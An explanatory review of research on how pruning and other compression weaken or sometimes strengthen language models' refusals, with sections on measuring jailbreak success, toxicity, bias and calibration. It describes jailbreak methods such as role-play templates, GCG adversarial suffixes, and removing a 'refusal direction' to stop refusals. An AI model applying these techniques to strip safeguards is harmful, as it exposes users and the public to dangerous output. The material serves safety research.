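# How pruning and compression change the safety and trustworthiness of language models

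## Pruning, safety training and the tests that connect them

Pruning makes a trained language model smaller or faster by deleting some of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input text into output. Many of a large model's billions of weights can be deleted without much visible loss. Developers usually choose which ones to delete so that the model stays good at predicting ordinary text. But other behaviours depend on the same weights, such as declining to help with a crime, treating social groups alike, giving true answers, and stating a confidence that matches how often the answers are right. Pruning can change any of these while barely changing the model's scores on the usual quality checks.

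Pruning makes models cheaper to run. A model with 175 billion weights takes up at least 320 GB in the common 16-bit format and needs five data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each (Frantar and Alistarh, *SparseGPT*, 2023). Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues pruned much smaller models in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), with one to two billion weights, a size that runs on phones, laptops and cheap servers. Companies are also moving models onto their own machines to keep sensitive data in-house, satisfy regulators and cut delays, according to *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A hosted chatbot can have separate filters that screen each request and answer. Someone who downloads an open model, compresses it and runs it privately has no such filters unless they install them, so the only safeguard is often whatever tendency to refuse survives in the weights.

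### What pruning removes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Most of its computation consists of multiplying such lists by weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. Row i of a matrix W produces one output number:

y_i = W_i1 · x_1 + W_i2 · x_2 + W_i3 · x_3 + …

Here x_1, x_2 and so on are the inputs. The weight W_ij sets how strongly input j raises or lowers output i. Deleting that weight means setting it to zero, so that input j no longer directly affects output i. The matrices are arranged in a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

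The simplest form is unstructured pruning, which deletes single weights wherever they happen to be. It leaves the most freedom in choosing them, but the zeros end up scattered, and ordinary hardware multiplies by a zero no faster than by any other number. Semi-structured or N:M pruning fixes how many zeros each short run of weights must have. In the 2:4 pattern, two of every four consecutive weights are zero, and recent NVIDIA chips can exploit that regularity to run faster. (The notation is a small trap. Frantar and Alistarh count the zeros, while other authors count the weights that may stay. For 2:4 and 4:8 the two readings agree. For the 1:4 pattern in *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), a study of pruning and social bias, one reading deletes a quarter of the weights and the other three quarters.)

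Structured pruning removes larger units, such as whole attention heads or whole blocks, and leaves an ordinary, smaller model that needs no special software. Dhoka and colleagues treated blocks whose output closely resembles their input as candidates for removal. The damage can be very uneven. After they removed two of Llama-3.2-1B's sixteen blocks, the model kept 43% of its score for following instructions and none of its score for calling software tools.

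Most of the research on safety concerns one-shot post-training pruning, which sets a share of a finished model's weights to zero in a single pass, with no retraining during the pass. The percentage of weights set to zero is called the sparsity, and studies calculate it over different parts of the model. Some prune nearly every matrix. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, pruned only the attention layers in their main experiments, so their 20% sparsity leaves far more of the model intact than pruning 20% of all the model's weights would.

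Unlike pruning, quantization keeps every weight but stores each one with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Healing is a short fine-tuning run (further training on a modest amount of data) after pruning, meant to restore lost abilities.

### Choosing which weights to delete

Every pruning method gives each weight an importance score, which estimates how much the model's behaviour would change without that weight, and removes the lowest-scoring weights first. The oldest and simplest score is magnitude, the weight's absolute value, since a weight near zero should contribute little.

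That reasoning fails when the inputs differ in scale, and in large language models they differ enormously: a few internal features reach about a hundred times the typical size. A tiny weight attached to one of those features can matter more than a large weight attached to a quiet one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiplied the two quantities. Their method, Wanda (short for "weights and activations"), scores each weight as

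S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

where ‖X_j‖₂ measures the strength of input j. To get it, one runs some sample text through the model, squares the value of input j at every token, adds the squares and takes the square root. The sample text is the calibration data; Sun and colleagues used 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. Wanda then compares scores only within a row, so at 50% sparsity every output loses half of its incoming weights.

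A made-up row of four weights shows the difference. In this example, the sample text is a single token and all inputs are positive, so each input's strength equals its value.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Input | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Magnitude score | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wanda score | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

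At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning deletes weights 3 and 4, while Wanda deletes weights 2 and 3. The unpruned row outputs 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.1. The output falls to 0.5 after magnitude pruning but only to 1.8 after Wanda, because Wanda keeps weight 4, the smallest in the row, which multiplies the largest input.

SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh) scores each weight by how much error deleting it would add to the layer's output if the other weights were adjusted to compensate. It then adjusts the remaining weights, which neither magnitude pruning nor Wanda does.

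Sun and colleagues compared all three methods at 50% sparsity on seven standard tests of reading and common sense. The average score of the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 fell from 59.7% to 51.1% under magnitude pruning, and to 56.2% under both Wanda and SparseGPT. For the 70-billion-weight version, Wanda and SparseGPT stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of the original's 67.1%. Researchers use "utility" to mean test averages like these and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. They also usually check perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text (lower is better). None of these checks includes a harmful request, so a model could stop refusing such requests altogether without any change in its scores.

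### How a model comes to refuse

After its first training, a language model continues whatever text it is given, including a request for a bomb recipe. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, some of which show a harmful request followed by a polite refusal. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training shifts the language model's weights towards answers that the second model rates highly. Models vary widely in how much of this training they receive. Of the three models that Hasan and colleagues pruned, Llama-2 Chat went through RLHF for safety, while Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2 had only fine-tuning.

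Refusing a request draws on general ability as well as safety training. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a request for steps to commit fraud. To refuse, a model has to understand what the request is for, recognise that fraud is harmful, and compose a reply that declines. Safety training does not build a separate refusal component; its effects and the model's general abilities are mixed together in the same matrices.

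A pruning method works from a much narrower description of what the model should keep. For each layer, SparseGPT looks for the pattern of deletions M and the adjusted weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

where X holds the layer's inputs on the calibration data, M is a grid of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. In words: keep the pruned layer's outputs close to the original layer's outputs on this sample of text. Wanda approximates the same goal without adjusting any weights. The expression has no term for refusal, or for fairness or truth. Those behaviours count only so far as they show up in the layer outputs for the sample, and web text contains few conversations in which an assistant turns someone down. (The choice of text also works the other way, since scores computed on examples of one behaviour can single out the weights behind it. *Large Language Models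 Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) applies pruning to harmful answers themselves.)

### Measuring refusal

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. It means little unless harmful and harmless requests are counted separately, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal, which is declining safe requests, using 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" It also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, and it distinguishes full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects but still answers.

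With Meta's original system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 Chat fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without it, the model fully refused 14% and partially refused 15.6%. Many of the early pruning studies used smaller models from the same family. If those models also refuse safe prompts, part of any drop in refusals after pruning may be an improvement. Working out how much requires measuring refusals on safe prompts separately.

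Dhoka and colleagues report a balanced score, the mean of the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on safe ones. This score can hide a large drop in refusals of unsafe prompts if the model also refuses fewer safe ones. Before pruning, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of safe ones, for a score of 0.73. One pruned and healed version refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of safe ones, for a score of 0.72.

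Counting refusals is error-prone. Dhoka and colleagues searched the opening of each response for 27 stock phrases, and at first their program missed refusals that Llama-3.2 had written with a curly apostrophe. After they fixed this, the program's labels matched a human reader's on 92% of 240 sampled responses.

### Measuring attacks

A jailbreak is an input or manipulation meant to make a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play. Others change how the model samples words, or append a string of odd-looking characters that a search program has found to work. GCG is the best-known search of this kind. The requests usually come from a fixed list, such as AdvBench, which has 520 harmful instructions, or HarmBench, which covers areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation.

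The attack success rate is the share of these attempts that succeed, so it depends on how success is defined. Wei and colleagues counted any response without a recognisable refusal phrase. Hasan and colleagues trained a model to sort responses into refused, incomplete and correct, and counted the last two as successful jailbreaks, although "incomplete" included answers that were irrelevant or wrong. This matters for pruning research because a badly damaged model may produce rambling text that neither refuses the request nor helps with it. Such a model would count as jailbroken under both of these rules, but as safe under a rule that required usable harmful content.

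*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight rules for judging attack success by applying them to the same responses. Under the GCG attack, a human annotator judged 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's to be successes, while the automatic rules gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama-2 was weaker according to the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%), but Llama-3 was weaker according to OpenAI's moderation tool (7.7% against 3.5%), largely because the tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Changing the cutoff on a five-point harm scale moved the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. These differences are small in absolute terms, and the human labels came from one person. All eight rules gave much higher success rates for a far stronger attack. A fifty-point jump after pruning would therefore appear under any of these rules, but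 a shift of two or three points might not.

The number of tries also matters, because a study that samples many responses to each prompt and scores the worst one measures something different from a study that samples only one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each rate must validly measure its own quantity. Rates from two different papers often fail the first condition, but rates for a pruned and an unpruned model meet it easily if both models face the same prompts, judge and number of tries.

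### Measuring toxicity and social bias

Toxicity tests measure how toxic a model's text is when the prompt doesn't ask for anything harmful. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from web pages as prompts and had models continue each one 25 times. A classifier gave every continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or higher. For GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, the two figures were 0.51 and 0.48.

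The classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Gehman and colleagues treat its score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reject this interpretation because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a sample that was half toxic, a far higher share than in real bodies of text. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Toxicity figures from different years are therefore not comparable unless someone has rescored the text. Rescoring with Perspective API will no longer be possible after 31 December 2026, the last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Some pruning studies used a different scorer. For example, Xu,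 Gupta and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's moderation tool in *Beyond Perplexity*.

Bias tests in question-answering form check whether a model fills gaps with stereotypes. *BBQ* (2021) provides 58,492 examples. A short text might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them struggled with a phone. In the ambiguous version the text does not settle the matter and the right answer is "unknown"; in the disambiguated version an added sentence settles it. *PakBBQ* (2025), a later adaptation, gives the standard score for disambiguated questions as

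s = 2 · (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

so that 0 means no lean, 1 means always the stereotype and −1 always its reverse. For ambiguous questions the score is s multiplied by the share of wrong answers, which rewards a model for admitting that it cannot tell.

Xu and colleagues used the same benchmark name but calculated simpler ratios instead of the standard score. If a model answers 100 ambiguous questions with "unknown" 70 times, with the stereotype 18 times and against it 12 times, the standard score is 0.30 × (2 × 18/30 − 1) = 0.06. Xu and colleagues divide 18 by 100 and get 0.18. On disambiguated questions, an even-handed model gets 0.5 under their ratio and 0 under the standard score.

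UnQover, from *UnQovering Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (2020), uses only questions that the text cannot answer. It fills a template with two people or groups and one attribute, such as two names and an occupation, and compares how strongly the model links each name to the attribute. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that UnQover has fewer than 30 hand-written templates. For a whole category such as religion, the summary score η ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how often the model's predictions are biased. For a single group, η ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign shows whether the model is biased against the group or in its favour.

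### Measuring truthfulness and confidence

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that each invite a common misconception. In one version, a trained classifier grades the model's free-form answers. Xu and colleagues wanted these answers to be informative as well as true, since "I don't know" is never false. Another version measures how much probability the model assigns to the true answers in a fixed set. A model can do well on one version and poorly on the other.

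Confidence calibration is a separate matter from truthfulness, and has nothing to do with the calibration data used in pruning. It describes how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

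ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 more at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1. On multiple-choice tests, the confidence usually comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters. A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. If it guesses among four options with 25% confidence and gets a quarter of them right, its ECE is zero. Readers therefore need to see accuracy alongside ECE, especially when pruning has removed half of a model's weights.

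## How ordinary pruning weakens refusal

A weight can be essential for refusing harmful requests and still get a very low importance score. Wanda and SparseGPT compute these scores from calibration data, usually web text that contains hardly any harmful requests. Some of a layer's inputs may be almost inactive on such text but strongly active when a user asks for help with a crime. The weights attached to those inputs get low scores, so the pruning method deletes them early.

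### Why the sample text matters

The invented row of weights below shows the arithmetic. Each input is equally strong on generic text and harmful requests, except input 3, which rises from 0.1 on generic text to 3.0 on harmful requests.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Input strength on generic text | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
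| Wanda score on generic text | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Input strength on harmful requests | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Wanda score on harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.30 |

Weight 3 scores far below the others on generic text, so Wanda deletes it first, but it has the highest score in the row on harmful requests. If the calibration data had been harmful requests, Wanda would have deleted weight 4 first and kept weight 3 even at 50% sparsity.

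The difference in damage is larger than the difference in scores. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, approximate the average squared change in a layer's output as

E‖Δy‖² ≈ Σ W_ij² · E[x_j²]

where the sum runs over the deleted weights and E is an average over the text. Each term is proportional to the square of the weight's Wanda score. For equal amounts of text, deleting weight 3 therefore does 900 times as much damage on harmful requests as on generic text (1.8² = 3.24 against 0.06² = 0.0036). SparseGPT's adjustments to the remaining weights offer little protection. They correct only errors that show up on the calibration data, where losing weight 3 causes almost none.

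Wanda takes the same share of weights from every row, so an output the model uses mainly for refusals gets no special protection. Both methods also prune one layer at a time without comparing the finished model's answers with the original's, so small errors in each layer can add up unnoticed. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, proposed a similar explanation for lost safety: if some weights support refusals but add little to general ability, a score based on general ability will rank them low.

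Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested this idea in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used Wanda to prune Llama-2-7B Chat and Llama-3-8B Instruct to 50% sparsity, once with each of two sets of calibration data. One set paired harmful requests from AdvBench with Llama-2's refusals. The other contained harmless instructions, from which they removed anything related to safety. They then tested the pruned models on 100 other AdvBench requests under four conditions: plain requests, requests with adversarial suffixes, and manipulated word sampling with and without the usual chat formatting.

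With the suffixes, the attack success rate on Llama-2 rose from 9% to 24% after pruning with harmless instructions, but only to 13% after pruning with refusals. On Llama-3 it rose from 1% to 13% with harmless instructions and to 4% with refusals. Across both models and all four conditions, pruning with refusals gave a lower attack success rate in seven of eight comparisons and the same rate in the eighth. Using refusals lowered Llama-2's average score on five standard tests of general ability by about two points, and Llama-3's by almost nothing. We would expect this pattern from the mechanism. However, the requests used for pruning and for testing came from the same list, so the experiment does not show whether the protection would extend to other kinds of harmful request.

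The choice of sample text affects other abilities in the same way. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 76.8% to 36.9% with the default web text as the sample, and to 55.0% with sample text drawn from mathematics and science questions.

The choice of calibration text cannot be the whole explanation, because magnitude pruning uses no calibration data and can still weaken refusal. When Chhabra and Khalili applied it to Llama-2, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 16% to 60%. The magnitude-pruned model also scored six to eight points below the Wanda-pruned ones on the five standard tests. Refusing depends on general ability, so broad damage to a model can also weaken its refusals.

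### Refusals after removing whole blocks

Dhoka and colleagues pruned four families of instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters by removing the blocks that changed their input least. They measured refusals on 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts from XSTest.

Refusals of unsafe prompts fell in every model family, from between 66% and 97% in the original models to between 29% and 51% in the pruned ones. The pruned models also lost nearly all their ability in function calling (writing a correct request to a software tool) and mathematics, keeping at most 5% and 7% of their original scores, respectively.

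The block scores came from 126 calibration examples, drawn equally from six pools rather than from generic web text. One pool mixed harmful requests with harmless ones, yet refusals still weakened. Each score is a single number for millions of weights, so a block that changes its input only slightly on average can still contain something that refusals depend on, and pruning removes the whole block.

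Dhoka and colleagues removed two blocks from Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B, and seven of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. They wanted damage that was severe but still measurable, and removing four of Llama's 16 blocks had pushed five of its six tested abilities down to chance level. Because the cuts differed in size, the results show which abilities suffer most within each model but not which family is the most robust.

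### Two refusal rates and a chance floor

After pruning, a model may refuse fewer unsafe prompts because it has become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it has become less inclined to refuse anything. Telling these apart requires measuring how often it refuses safe prompts as well, since the refusal rate on unsafe prompts doesn't reliably predict this. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.03 between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones across 21 models. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

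The balanced score that Dhoka and colleagues report combines the two rates. If u is the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and b the refusal rate on safe ones, the score is

(u + 1 − b) / 2

A model that refuses everything scores 0.5, and so does one that refuses nothing. A score of 0.5 therefore means no ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. This makes the share of the score that survives pruning misleading. For Llama-3.2-1B, the published figures fit a fall from 0.835 to 0.63, so the model kept 0.63 / 0.835, or 75%, of its score. Subtracting the chance floor from both numbers gives

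(0.63 − 0.5) / (0.835 − 0.5) = 0.13 / 0.335 ≈ 0.39

Only 39% of the model's performance above chance survived.

The corrected figure measures how much of the gap between the two refusal rates is left after pruning, because the score minus 0.5 equals (u − b) / 2, half that gap. Llama refused unsafe prompts 67 percentage points more often than safe ones before pruning and 26 points more often afterward. The table gives the same calculation for all four models.

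| Model | Balanced score kept | Kept after chance correction | Refusal gap before pruning | Refusal gap after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75% | 39% | 67 points | 26 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80% | 37% | 46 points | 17 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 77% | 29% | 48 points | 14 points |
| OLMo-2-1B | 85% | 64% | 70 points | 45 points |

Qwen, which had refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of safe ones, became less inclined to refuse either kind. After pruning, its balanced score was about 0.58, so its refusal rate on unsafe prompts and its compliance rate on safe ones added up to about 1.17. Since no pruned model refused more than 51% of the unsafe prompts, Qwen must have complied with at least 66% of the safe ones, which means it refused at most about a third of them. Pruning thus lowered both of Qwen's refusal rates. Users would welcome the drop on safe prompts,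 but the drop on unsafe prompts was larger, and the gap between the two shrank. (Healing can move the two rates again, in either direction.)

Even with the correction, refusal suffered less on average than any of the other six abilities Dhoka and colleagues tested except instruction following. This may be partly because some tests are scored more strictly than others. A function call counts only if the function's name and all its arguments are right, whereas a response counts as a refusal if its first 300 characters contain one stock phrase.

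The phrase-matching program agreed with a human reader on 92% of sampled responses. Of the responses it marked as refusals, 94% were refusals, but it found only 88% of all the refusals in the sample. The reader, one of the researchers, did not see which model had written a response or how the program had classified it. The 92% figure pools responses from original, pruned and healed models. If pruned models phrase their refusals more oddly, the program will miss more of them and overstate the drop. This could account for a few points, but hardly for Qwen's fall from 97% to 51% or less. A more serious limitation is that nobody checked whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, so even a nonsensical reply counts as compliance.

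### Measurements on larger models

Models with 7 to 11 billion parameters show the same tendency, with large differences between models. von Rad and colleagues used Wanda and SparseGPT to remove half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, once without restrictions on which weights to remove and once in the 2:4 pattern. The table shows the percentage of misuse requests each model refused and its accuracy on the MMLU exam, where guessing gives 25%.

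| | Llama: misuse refused | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: misuse refused | Qwen: MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 87.0 | 61.4 | 91.0 | 71.8 |
| Wanda, 50% | 77.9 | 40.6 | 85.9 | 67.0 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 80.1 | 48.3 | 81.9 | 66.7 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 59.5 | 27.6 | 83.8 | 54.3 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68.3 | 28.3 | 79.4 | 55.6 |

Refusals fell in all eight pruned models. The 2:4 pattern, which leaves less choice about which weights to delete, did more damage in all four comparisons. Llama's refusals fell most where it also lost nearly all its exam knowledge, which suggests that pruning damaged the model as a whole. Qwen kept more of its refusals and its exam knowledge.

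The same study's summary safety score hides these losses because it averages the share of its original score that a model keeps on three tests: refusing misuse, resisting jailbreaks, and answering safe XSTest prompts. Llama pruned by Wanda to the 2:4 pattern kept 68% on misuse but reached 105% on jailbreaks and 114% on safe prompts, for an average of 96%. One would expect a model that refuses less of everything to score higher on safe prompts.

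The rise on jailbreaks is not very reliable, because von Rad and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 8 of 13 jailbreak responses, compared with 13 of 13 misuse responses. Some values are also identical in the jailbreak and misuse results, such as the unpruned Llama's 86.97. This may reflect a copying error, so the misuse figures are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its exact size.

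Li and colleagues studied six models that take images as well as text and have 7 to 11 billion parameters. They pruned each model to 50% sparsity with Wanda. They used Llama Guard, a separate safety model, to classify each response to a harmful request as safe or unsafe. The share of unsafe responses rose for every model, by 2.8 to 15.5 percentage points.

These increases were not proportional to the loss of general ability. In Qwen2.5-VL, unsafe responses rose from 1.9% to 14.5%, while the average score on two tests of understanding images and documents fell only from 90.8 to 88.6. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna lost about six points on those tests, but its unsafe responses rose by only 2.8 percentage points.

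The pruning method also mattered. At the same sparsity, SparseGPT raised Qwen2.5-VL's unsafe responses only to 3.1%, although it reduced general ability slightly more than Wanda did. SNIP, which scores weights by how strongly they affect the model's prediction error, raised unsafe responses to 6.4%. But von Rad and colleagues found that SparseGPT preserved more refusals than Wanda in Llama and fewer in Qwen.

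### Lost refusals or lost comprehension

A pruned model may fail to refuse because it no longer understands the request or can no longer write a coherent reply. Phrase matching cannot distinguish these failures from willingness to help, so the refusal results of Dhoka and colleagues and of Chhabra and Khalili do not show which occurred. The rule that Li and colleagues used distinguishes them better, since nonsense has no harmful content for Llama Guard to flag. That rule's results and the nearly unchanged scores on ordinary tasks make Qwen2.5-VL a fairly clear case of a model that still functioned but refused less.

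Elluru and colleagues pruned LLaVA-v1.6-13B, another model that takes images and text, with Wanda at four levels of sparsity and tested it on 420 harmful inputs. They used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge separately whether each response refused the request and whether it made sense. The last column of the table gives refusals as a share of the coherent responses.

| Sparsity | Genuine refusal | Incoherent | Coherent harmful answer | Refusals among coherent responses |
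| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |

Up to 30% sparsity, the model mostly stayed coherent, and harmful answers and a small amount of nonsense replaced some of its refusals. Between 30% and 50%, the main change was that the model became incoherent. The effect of 50% pruning on the attack success rate depended on how the same responses were scored. The rate rose from 61% to 78% when every response except a genuine refusal counted as a successful attack, but fell from 61% to 56% when only coherent harmful answers counted.

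The last column shows that refusals fell from 39% to 28% even among responses that made sense, so broken output does not explain the whole decline. However, the original model often failed to refuse, and the result may not carry over to models that start out refusing nearly everything. Elluru and colleagues also noticed incoherent responses that superficially resembled refusals. A phrase-matching program could count those as refusals, so it can overcount refusals as well as undercount them.

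Chhabra and Khalili examined the internal states of pruned models. Earlier research had found that a model's internal states differ between harmful and harmless requests along a "refusal direction", computed as the difference between the average internal states for the two kinds of request. Removing this direction from the internal states stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Both interventions still worked after pruning. The pruned models therefore still represented the two kinds of request differently and could still refuse, which is evidence against a complete loss of comprehension.

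Pruning did change the direction itself, and Chhabra and Khalili attribute the lost safety to that change. Their own measurements fit this explanation poorly, because for both Llama-2 and Llama-3 the direction changed more in the pruned model that resisted attacks better. They measured the change by cosine similarity, where 1 means the direction is unchanged and 0 means the old and new directions are unrelated. For Llama-2, the similarity was 0.54 after pruning with harmless instructions and 0.35 after pruning with refusals. For Llama-3, it was 0.90 and 0.73. The selection procedure also often took the new direction from a different layer or token position than the original, which could lower the similarity by itself.

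A related form of compression can weaken refusals with very little loss of knowledge. In mixture-of-experts models, each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Operators can make such a model faster by running fewer experts per token, without deleting any weights. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) kept about two thirds of the selected experts in models with 7 to 57 billion parameters. They sent the models 472 harmful requests inside a jailbreak that tells the model not to apologise or add disclaimers.

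The share of harmful answers rose significantly in three of nine models, by 18.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Rerunning an unmodified model changed the share by at most 2.75 points. The increase for Qwen1.5-MoE was smaller, at 13.6 points, when people labeled the answers. MMLU accuracy in these three models fell by less than two points.

Potraghloo and colleagues also examined when the change happens. When the model used all its selected experts to read the prompt and produce the first token, and the reduced number after that, at most 0.9 points of the increase remained. Leaving out experts therefore mattered mainly at the start, where the model begins either a refusal or an answer. But two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3, gave fewer harmful answers with fewer experts.

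## When moderate pruning raises resistance to jailbreaks

Moderate pruning can make a model harder to jailbreak. Hasan and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama-2 Chat refused more jailbreak prompts after they deleted a fifth of its attention weights, while its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. When they deleted more, refusals fell again. If this held for models in general, developers could use pruning to make a model both smaller and safer without further training. The evidence is reasonably good for one model and one set of prompts, but much weaker beyond that.

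### The experiment on three chat models

Hasan and colleagues wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories: misinformation, cybercrime, hate speech, drugs and dangerous practices, and other unlawful activities. They inserted each task into ten jailbreak templates, making 2,250 prompts. Four templates are role-plays, three are meant to shift the model's attention away from the request, and three rely on a claimed special authority or mode in which the usual rules are off. In a role-play called KEVIN, the model is supposed to answer as a user of the forum 4chan who cares nothing for laws or ethics.

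The researchers tested Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, each with about 7 billion weights. They used Wanda to prune only the attention layers, to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. Attention layers hold about a third of Llama-2's weights, so 20% attention sparsity removes only about 6% of the model's weights. That is far less than the 50% removed in most studies of how pruning weakens refusals.

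Llama-2's refusals rose by 8.5% on average across the five categories. They peaked at 20% sparsity, and at 30% the model refused less often than the unpruned original. Vicuna's refusals rose less, and Mistral, which had refused almost nothing in some categories before pruning, showed essentially no increase. In one example, the unpruned Llama-2 answered a KEVIN prompt with several dangerous drug combinations, while the version at 20% sparsity refused.

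The benchmark scores in the table are for Llama-2. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and AltQA tests whether a model can find a number in a document of about 2,000 tokens.

| | Unpruned | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 48.3 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.6 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 76.9 |
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| AltQA | 52.2 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 48.7 |

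At 20% sparsity the losses are small. At 30%, scores on mathematics and document search have each dropped by about four points, so refusals fall at the same level of pruning that first clearly damages general ability.

The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, matched human labels on all 59 validation examples, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. Because the scoring rule counted even irrelevant answers as successful jailbreaks, confusion in the pruned model is unlikely to have caused the rise in resistance at 20% pruning, though it may have contributed to the decline at 30%. The rule also means that the study measured willingness to attempt a harmful task, not how much usable harm the answers contained. Hasan and colleagues noticed that even the unpruned models gave vaguer, less malicious answers to the more elaborate templates.

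### How firm the numbers are

If the 8.5% is a difference in percentage points, chance variation between individual prompts cannot explain it, because with 2,250 prompts per model the standard error of the difference is at most 1.5 points. But the prompts are not independent, since each of the ten templates is used 225 times. If pruning made only two or three templates ineffective, average resistance could have risen just as much, and the gain might not extend to new templates.

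Hasan and colleagues tested Llama-2 in two smaller experiments with requests from AdvBench. In one, they ran GCG, the automated search for adversarial suffixes, for 500 steps on each of the first ten requests and labelled the results by hand. In the other, they put AdvBench requests into their own jailbreak templates.

| Sparsity | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
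| GCG successes, out of 10 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Template prompts not refused, out of 5,720 | 21 | 16 | 14 | 25 | not tested |

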